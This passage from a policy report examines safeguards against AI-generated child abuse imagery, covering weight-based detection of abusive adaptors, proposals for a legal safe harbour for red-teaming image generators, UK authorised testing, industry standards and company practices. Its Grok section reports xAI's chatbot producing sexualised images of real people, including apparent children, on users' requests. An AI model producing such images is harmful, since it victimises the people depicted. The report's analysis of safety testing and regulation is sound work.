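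Another method examines an adaptor's weights without running the model. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) finds the main direction in which an adaptor changes each layer of the model, then uses these directions to infer what the adaptor was trained on. This is cheaper because it needs no specialised processors. But Suriyakumar and colleagues found that a simpler weight-based classifier partly recognised quirks of particular training datasets rather than the harmful subject. Such a classifier could fail when an offender trains an adaptor on new pictures.

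Both methods help a platform decide which files to host. Gaussian probing detects whether someone trained an adaptor directly on abuse material, but it isn't designed to catch harmful abilities that arise when users combine several adaptors or merge models. It also doesn't measure how often a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT would fail against a determined user, which OpenAI would need to know about its own safeguards.

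### The blueprint's two requests

In the Child Safety Blueprint, OpenAI asks the states for a safe harbour covering good-faith efforts to detect and report exploitation, preserve evidence, develop protective technology, and conduct "safety research and red-teaming". It asks federal policymakers for "clear protections" for companies that red-team image generators in good faith "with the U.S. Department of Justice". The wording does not specify whether the department would supervise the tests or only agree not to prosecute.

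OpenAI needs both state and federal protection, because a state can't protect anyone from federal charges. Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM, for example, has an exception for adversarial testing, but Mithani points out that testers there remain exposed to stricter federal law. The several ways to provide protection differ mainly in how long it would last and whom it would cover.

| Option | Whom it would protect | Main weakness |
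|---|---|---|
| State safe harbour | Testers facing state charges | Federal charges remain possible |
| Act of Congress | Testers facing federal charges | Hard to pass; state charges remain possible unless the act overrides state law |
| Public Justice Department policy | Anyone who meets its conditions | A later administration can withdraw it |
| Executive order | Anyone who meets its conditions | A later president can revoke it |
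| Private agreement with the department | One company | Impractical for a whole industry |

The Justice Department adopted such a policy in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. The department's definition of such research, discussed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), requires testers to avoid harming people and to use their findings mainly to improve security. A policy would be a weaker protection for CSAM testing because federal law sets no time limit for prosecuting most CSAM felonies. A future administration that withdrew the policy could in theory prosecute companies for tests carried out years earlier. A company could argue that it had relied on the government's promise, but few would want to depend on that defense.

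### Where the US proposals stand

In New York, OpenAI backed updates to the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act (A3997/S3174). OpenAI's *Memorandum of Support* praises the legislation for clearly protecting responsible reporting, cooperation, and proactive work to "detect, classify, monitor, and mitigate" harmful AI-generated content. The memorandum mentions stress-testing only as one of OpenAI's existing commitments and doesn't specify whether the bill would let a company generate illegal images to test a model. A court could reasonably decide that "mitigate" doesn't cover such testing.

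The current status of the New York bill is unclear. MultiState's *AI Policy Overview New York* lists a separate 2025 budget law that prohibited sexual deepfakes depicting CSAM. That law expanded what is illegal, whereas OpenAI wanted protection for people trying to prevent such material.

No bill in Congress appears to protect CSAM red teaming. One related Senate bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would instead have a federal agency write voluntary guidance on removing known CSAM from training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. Another, the *SAFE KIDS Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced by John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would require chatbot companies to assess risks to children before launch, before major updates and every year. It would also forbid them to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that encourages users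 to create sexualised depictions of children.

The SAFE KIDS Act's provisions on risk assessment don't mention an exemption for testers. A company could therefore have a legal duty to assess whether its product makes CSAM but not be allowed to test this directly. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Authorised testing in the UK

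British developers can also be criminally liable for making or possessing abuse images, even when they are testing a model's safety (PublicTechnology, *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material*, 2025). In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers (UK government, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). It also planned an expert group to prevent leaks, protect sensitive data and support the testers' wellbeing.

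*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) explains that ministers would make regulations giving authorised people a defence to specified offences committed during testing. The government widened its original proposal to include other child abuse content, such as advice on grooming, as well as extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. Authorised testers could therefore examine a chatbot's text as well as an image generator's pictures.

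The plan became part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The act also makes it an offence to make or possess software designed or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A platform that keeps a suspicious adaptor to examine it might need protection from this offence too. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* confirms that ministers may let organisations possess such software for testing.

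However, the scheme doesn't seem to be operating yet. Only some of the act's provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The new offence was not yet in force in August, and ministers do not appear to have made the regulations that would authorise testers. Until they do, a British company is in much the same position as an American one.

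### Should testers have a safe harbour?

Supporters argue that nobody should trust a safeguard that hasn't been tested against realistic attacks. Hanson's letter makes this case for the UK, pointing out that without such tests developers can't tell when their protections fail or whether a fix has worked. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy researcher and prominent American supporter of a safe harbour, told Mithani that red teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. For example, red teamers can't find out the value of *q* in the calculation above.

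The argument became more urgent in January 2026 after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had produced sexualised images of people without their consent, and some countries banned it. Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbour (Stanford HAI, *Riana Pfefferkorn*). According to a Newser summary, she compared the situation to cybersecurity, where the government protected researchers only after major attacks by Russian hackers.

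Grok is a weaker example of the law preventing safety testing than it seems, because xAI could have used photographs of consenting adults to test whether Grok would undress people, without risking prosecution under CSAM laws. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI is very interested in making its model safer. A safe harbour removes an obstacle for companies that want to test their models, but it doesn't give other companies a reason to start.

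Critics in Britain made the same point about authorised testing. In a parliamentary debate quoted in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*, a supporter of a stricter amendment called the government's legal defence for testing "permission, not obligation". The amendment would have required companies to assess risks and address any they found within 14 days. This criticism supports adding a duty to test, which makes more sense if testers have legal protection.

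American opponents worry more about whom the law would help. Pfefferkorn has heard the argument in Congress that making red teaming safer would only benefit large technology companies that deserve punishment. Opponents also fear that offenders would pose as safety workers to generate CSAM with impunity. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. This would exclude most impostors, but also independent researchers, so companies would largely be checking their own work.

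The hardest objection is that realistic tests create new abuse images. A model might reproduce a real victim's face, a file might leak, and somebody may have to look at the results. Supporters can reply that a few images on a secure server are better than thousands in circulation. This is persuasive if the tests lead to fixes and the company deletes the images, but a safe harbour would not guarantee either unless it required both.

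OpenAI anticipates some of this criticism and makes a real concession to people who fear immunity for careless companies. Its blueprint limits the safe harbour to good-faith safety work and adds that it "should not shield negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct". A company that released a model after discovering that it produced CSAM could hardly claim protection for the release.

But the limit is vague. Generating CSAM for a test is unlawful today, so excluding all "unlawful" conduct would defeat the purpose of the safe harbour. OpenAI presumably means conduct that is unlawful for some other reason, and a statute would have to specify this. The blueprint also doesn't define negligent testing or set rules on who may test, how many images they may create, how they should store them or when they must delete them. It therefore partly answers critics who worry about careless companies, but barely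 addresses impostors or the creation of new images.

Congress could answer these objections with a narrower law. It could authorise testers by name, as the UK plans to do, and include independent researchers who work in a secure facility. The law could protect only the creation and temporary possession of test images, so that victims could still sue over a product that later harmed them. It should also require companies to fix serious flaws before release. Finally, it should specify how to report test images, because otherwise a company might send NCMEC a report about its own staff for each failure it found.

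## Are these safeguards an industry-wide standard?

OpenAI does not claim that every AI company already follows the blueprint's safeguards. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that its work had shown where "stronger, shared standards are needed across the industry", which implies that the industry still lacks them. In the blueprint, OpenAI recommends the safeguards to providers in general as "best practices" and does not present them as a description of what companies already do.

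Seven months later, OpenAI told developers that its checklist for them was not "a universal standard of care". In law, a standard of care is the level of caution expected of a reasonable company, and a company that falls below it may have to compensate the people it harms. If a victim sued the maker of an image-editing app, her lawyer might cite OpenAI's checklist to show what a careful developer would have done. The disclaimer makes that argument harder. OpenAI can still call for shared standards, but the disclaimer leaves each developer to decide which safeguards it needs.

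The blueprint's most impressive endorsement comes from state attorneys general Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown. They launched their AI task force in November 2025 with partners including OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025). OpenAI is the task force's industry co-chair, so Jackson and Brown were endorsing a partner's work. Their opinion still carries weight because their offices see how these crimes unfold and what the evidence looks like.

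Their reservation that a voluntary framework depends on specific commitments and accountability also applies to the blueprint, which has no signatories and no procedure for checking compliance. OpenAI writes throughout about what providers "should" do, so the blueprint doesn't bind even OpenAI.

### Four candidates for a standard

The 2024 Safety by Design principles come closest to a standard that companies have accepted. Thorn (2024) lists ten companies that agreed to them that April: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Stability AI, the model-sharing site Civitai and the film-effects company Metaphysic. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July. All of them promised to publish their progress.

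All eleven signatories have published something, but the level of detail varies widely. For the report covering April 2024 to April 2025, eight answered Thorn's survey, while Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI supplied only links to their own reports. The gap analysis in Portnoff and Simpson, which companies could decline, covers only Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI. We therefore know most about the shortcomings of the smaller signatories, although the larger ones have far more users.

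The second candidate is a draft from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose standards include the one behind Wi-Fi. Its standards arm, IEEE SA, approved the project, P3462, in March 2024. The draft covers the development, deployment and maintenance of text, image, video and audio models, whether or not the developer releases them openly. Michael Simpson, who co-wrote Thorn's progress report, chairs the working group. Thorn reported that the group voted in September 2025 to send the draft to ballot.

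P3462 still appears to be a draft. In August 2026, IEEE SA's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* listed it without a year of approval. IEEE SA (2026) approved 16 new standards between June and September, but P3462 was not among them. If approved, it will be a "recommended practice", which in IEEE's terminology means that companies should follow it but don't have to. IEEE SA could still certify compliance with it, as it already certifies age-verification systems against one of its own standards.

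Thorn also counts NIST AI 100-4 as a standard, but the description in its subtitle, an overview of technical approaches, is more accurate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published the document in November 2024, and Thorn advised on it. It covers the risks of synthetic content, including AI-generated CSAM. Developers can use it to learn how watermarks and detectors work, but it contains no list of requirements to meet.

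The newest candidate for an industry-wide standard is the *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention*, a protocol that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wrote with Thorn. Thorn (2025) announced it on 17 December 2025 as an expansion of the 2024 principles. It addresses model developers, platforms that host models, and other intermediaries. AISI says in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that it hopes the protocol will help establish a baseline, but it only "encourages" organisations to adopt it.

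In January 2026 the British government was asked in Parliament whether it would make the protocol mandatory for all AI developers. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that "no option is off the table" but made no commitment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed up to the principles of "earlier forms of this guidance", which refers to the nine broad principles of 2024. Accepting those principles did not commit the companies to the more detailed protocol, which was written a year and a half later.

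Thorn helped to write or shape all four documents, so their demands on companies shouldn't conflict. The disadvantage is that the field depends heavily on the judgement of one organisation, which also sells some of the detection software that companies need to follow its advice. A ballot among IEEE's reviewers is useful partly because it lets people outside this small group assess the recommendations.

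### What companies say they do

No other AI company appears to have publicly adopted OpenAI's blueprint. The launch announcement includes praise from attorneys general and NCMEC, but none from a competitor. A month later, Runway described its own approach to child safety without mentioning the blueprint. Although Runway wasn't one of the eleven signatories to Thorn's principles, McDowell wrote that its approach closely follows them and that they "set an industry standard". This is only one company's choice, but it suggests that Thorn's principles are closer to an industry standard than the blueprint is.

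A company can follow much of the blueprint without adopting it. Runway looks for attempts to create CSAM, has people review all flagged content, and permanently bans anyone who breaks its rule against sexual content involving children. It sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025. The table shows what seven of Thorn's signatories said about three basic safeguards in the period to spring 2025. Some will have changed their practices since then.

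| Company | Scans uploads for known CSAM | Checks outputs for abuse | Tests models for child safety risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, in its own apps | Yes (text only) | Yes, all models |
| Google | Yes | Has "guardrails", without details | Yes |
| Meta | Yes, in its service for developers | Yes, before users see them | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Uses its own classifier; stopped using Thorn's hash matching | Not yet | Yes, with automated tests |
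| Civitai | Does not accept pictures as input to its hosted models | Yes, with 75–80% accuracy | Not for models that users upload |
| Invoke | Not yet | Not yet | Builds no models |

The four largest companies in the table all prohibit the generation of child sexual abuse material, scan at least some uploads, test their models and report what they find to NCMEC. Large American developers, at least, therefore share a core set of practices.

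Companies that give similar answers can still differ widely in what they do, though. Meta and Google both say they filter CSAM out of their training data, but Meta makes an exception for data from platforms that it believes already screen for CSAM. It bases that belief partly on whether the platform publicly says it does. If a platform screens less well than it claims, Meta could train on CSAM that the platform missed.

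A pledge can also fail to cover a company's suppliers. Mistral AI signed the pledge, but its chatbot offered image generation through a model from Black Forest Labs, which isn't among the eleven signatories. Portnoff and Simpson found that Mistral had not yet confirmed what Black Forest Labs does to limit its models' ability to produce CSAM.

OpenAI was slower to introduce warnings than several of the companies it was advising. By spring 2025, Anthropic had trained its model to respond to apparent requests for CSAM with prevention messages, and Meta was directing users who made such requests to hotlines. Civitai warned users in real time and suspended those who persisted. OpenAI did not tell Thorn about any comparable messages, and it announced warnings in ChatGPT only in November 2026, after it had recommended "friction" to other companies.

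Civitai published the most detailed figures. Since joining the commitments, it had detected 338,292 prompts that sought to sexualise children and shown almost 1.7 million warnings. It had also removed 282 models that could produce abuse material, and allowed 15 of them back after adding protections. These figures reflect both real work by Civitai and the level of demand on a site for sharing image models. But Civitai still lacked basic safeguards. It hosted models without first testing whether they could produce CSAM, and it did not compare images on its site with child protection organisations' hash lists.

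Progress reports from the Tech Coalition's wider membership are even harder to interpret. According to the coalition's *2025 Transparency report*, 60 companies completed 317 "mileposts" (changes to a product, policy or operation) in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. Rewriting a reporting policy and installing a classifier might each count as one, so the total shows that companies were active but not how much abuse they prevented.

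### The Grok scandal

The clearest evidence against an industry-wide standard comes from xAI, which isn't among the eleven signatories either. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. Most of the targets were women, but some were children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online platforms, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that time, using software to identify the sexualised ones and having people check those that seemed to show children.

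The estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere between roughly 18,000 and 28,000. The group's definition of "sexualised" creates more uncertainty than chance does. It included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so many of the 23,000 may not have met the legal definition of CSAM. The group also didn't examine the original photographs, in which some of the people may already have been wearing swimwear. Even if only one in twenty of the images of children was illegal, Grok would have produced more than 1,000 illegal images in less than two weeks.

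xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify but still let them make the pictures. A few days later, in mid-January, X said that it would stop everyone from using Grok there to put real people into revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation into X. California's attorney general and the European Commission also opened investigations that month.

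Users made simple requests in public, and xAI's product lacked a safeguard that competitors already had. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o nine months earlier, for example, it did not let users edit realistic pictures of children. xAI evidently did not have to follow its competitors' common practice.

X tightened its rules while governments were blocking the product and opening investigations, which suggests that the prospect of enforcement influenced the company more than best practices had. The case doesn't prove that either a pledge or a law would have prevented the scandal. Companies that signed a pledge also reported gaps, and Britain's Online Safety Act and many countries' laws against CSAM were already in force.

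### Tools that pledges cannot reach

xAI at least has a public reputation, investors and offices that a regulator can visit. The maker of a nudify app may have none of these, and creating fake nudes is the purpose of the product. No voluntary code will persuade such a company to block its customers' main request.

Signatories can make these apps harder to find. Meta told Portnoff and Simpson that it bans ads for them and usually finishes reviewing ads within 24 hours, before they run. It also shares information about the apps with other companies through Lantern. But it acknowledged that operators set up new web addresses when it blocks the old ones. Civitai had removed 19 nudifying tools, but Thorn found it still had no consistent process for detecting them. Thorn described hosting platforms and search engines as "untapped chokepoints" because many platforms do not check models before offering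 them, and many search engines do not remove abusive tools from their results.

AI coding tools may offer another route to this material, because people can use them to build nudify apps. Thorn warned in October 2025 that it wasn't yet seeing meaningful measures to prevent this. A company can therefore have excellent filters on its own image generator while its coding assistant helps someone build an unfiltered one. The blueprint's call to detect "high-risk prompts" could cover such coding requests, but OpenAI doesn't mention them.

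Open-weight tools are even harder to control, as Invoke's two products show. Invoke detected 3,302 abusive prompts in the version it runs itself and reported all of them to NCMEC. It also offers free software that people run on their own computers. Both versions block models known to have been made for CSAM, but Invoke can't see what users of the free version do, so it has no comparable figures for that version.

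Older models also remain in circulation, and a new standard can influence only future releases. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular base model among offenders on dark web child abuse forums in November 2024, three months after Runway withdrew its copy, according to Thorn research cited by Portnoff and Simpson. AISI accepts that checking models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, and is studying how offenders make and exchange the material so it can find other points at which to intervene.

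### What the law requires

Most American law in this area punishes people who create or share abuse images and does not set rules for how developers build their products. More than half of the 45 state laws against AI-generated or altered CSAM date from 2024 or 2025. A ban on these images doesn't by itself require the company behind an image generator to clean its training data, test its model or filter its outputs.

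Federal law has similar limits. It requires online platforms to report CSAM they find, but not to look for it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. This helps a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her, but only after somebody has made and posted the picture.

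British law places more responsibility on companies. The Online Safety Act requires services to find and remove CSAM proactively, as Narayan told Parliament. The Crime and Policing Act's new offence for abuse-image software fits a nudify app made for pictures of children, or a model trained on CSAM. It fits a general-purpose generator with carelessly built filters less well, because the developer neither designed nor adapted the generator for abuse.

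The European Union has gone further by banning nudification apps through an amendment to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban had taken effect in December. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it applies from 2 December and also covers AI-generated CSAM. The ban gives authorities a basis for acting against an app before they find an individual victim, but it is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. Enforcement will be easiest against companies with a business in Europe, and hardest against anonymous operators abroad and software that people have already downloaded.

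The AI Act also affects developers of general-purpose models. Thorn says its advice on the Act's code of practice helped secure requirements for companies to document how they remove CSAM from training data and to treat CSAM as a systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but it has more force than a free-standing pledge because companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act, which is legally binding.

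Mistral AI's answers to Thorn suggest that binding rules can both prompt and delay safeguards. The company planned to improve its testing to meet the AI Act's requirements, but it was waiting for the final details before settling its approach to provenance marks or adding a child safety section to its model cards.

### Voluntary practice or legal duties?

The best argument for voluntary practice is speed. OpenAI presents better reporting as a way to improve results "without waiting for new laws". Companies that accepted Thorn's principles in April 2024 could begin work the next day, while the IEEE draft, begun a month earlier, still seems to be awaiting approval. Legal duties can also be delayed, as when the amendment that introduced the EU's nudify ban postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

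Voluntary rules are also easier to revise when offenders change their methods. AISI lists reliable detection of CSAM in training data and model outputs as an unsolved problem. A law that required perfect detection would be impossible to follow, and companies might respond with paperwork instead of better safeguards. Companies may also be more candid when an admission can't lead to a fine. Invoke and Mistral both let Thorn publish that they did not check outputs for AI-generated CSAM, and they might have answered more vaguely if they had risked a penalty.

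But voluntary safeguards cover only the companies that choose to adopt them, and those companies can later drop them. Mistral, for example, stopped using Thorn's hash matching without breaking any rule. More careful companies also bear costs that their competitors avoid, such as losing customers when a filter wrongly refuses a harmless request. A legal duty would apply to careless competitors too. Thorn, which runs the main voluntary scheme, itself wants safeguards to become "measurable and auditable" and supports technical standards partly because they make outside audits possible.

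A duty to scan everything could backfire in the United States. The Constitution restricts searches by the government, but generally not searches that a private company chooses to make. If the law forced companies to search their users' files, defendants could argue that the companies were acting for the government and needed a warrant. A court that agreed might exclude the evidence, and an offender could go free.

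American lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by regulating image generators instead of requiring searches of users' files. They could require anyone who offers a generator to the public to assess it for child safety before release, give the results to a regulator, and filter the generator's outputs. Upload scanning would stay voluntary. The law should set these duties and leave the technical methods to a standard that experts can update, such as P3462 if the IEEE approves it. Lawmakers would also have to give testers legal protection so that the assessment could include realistic tests.
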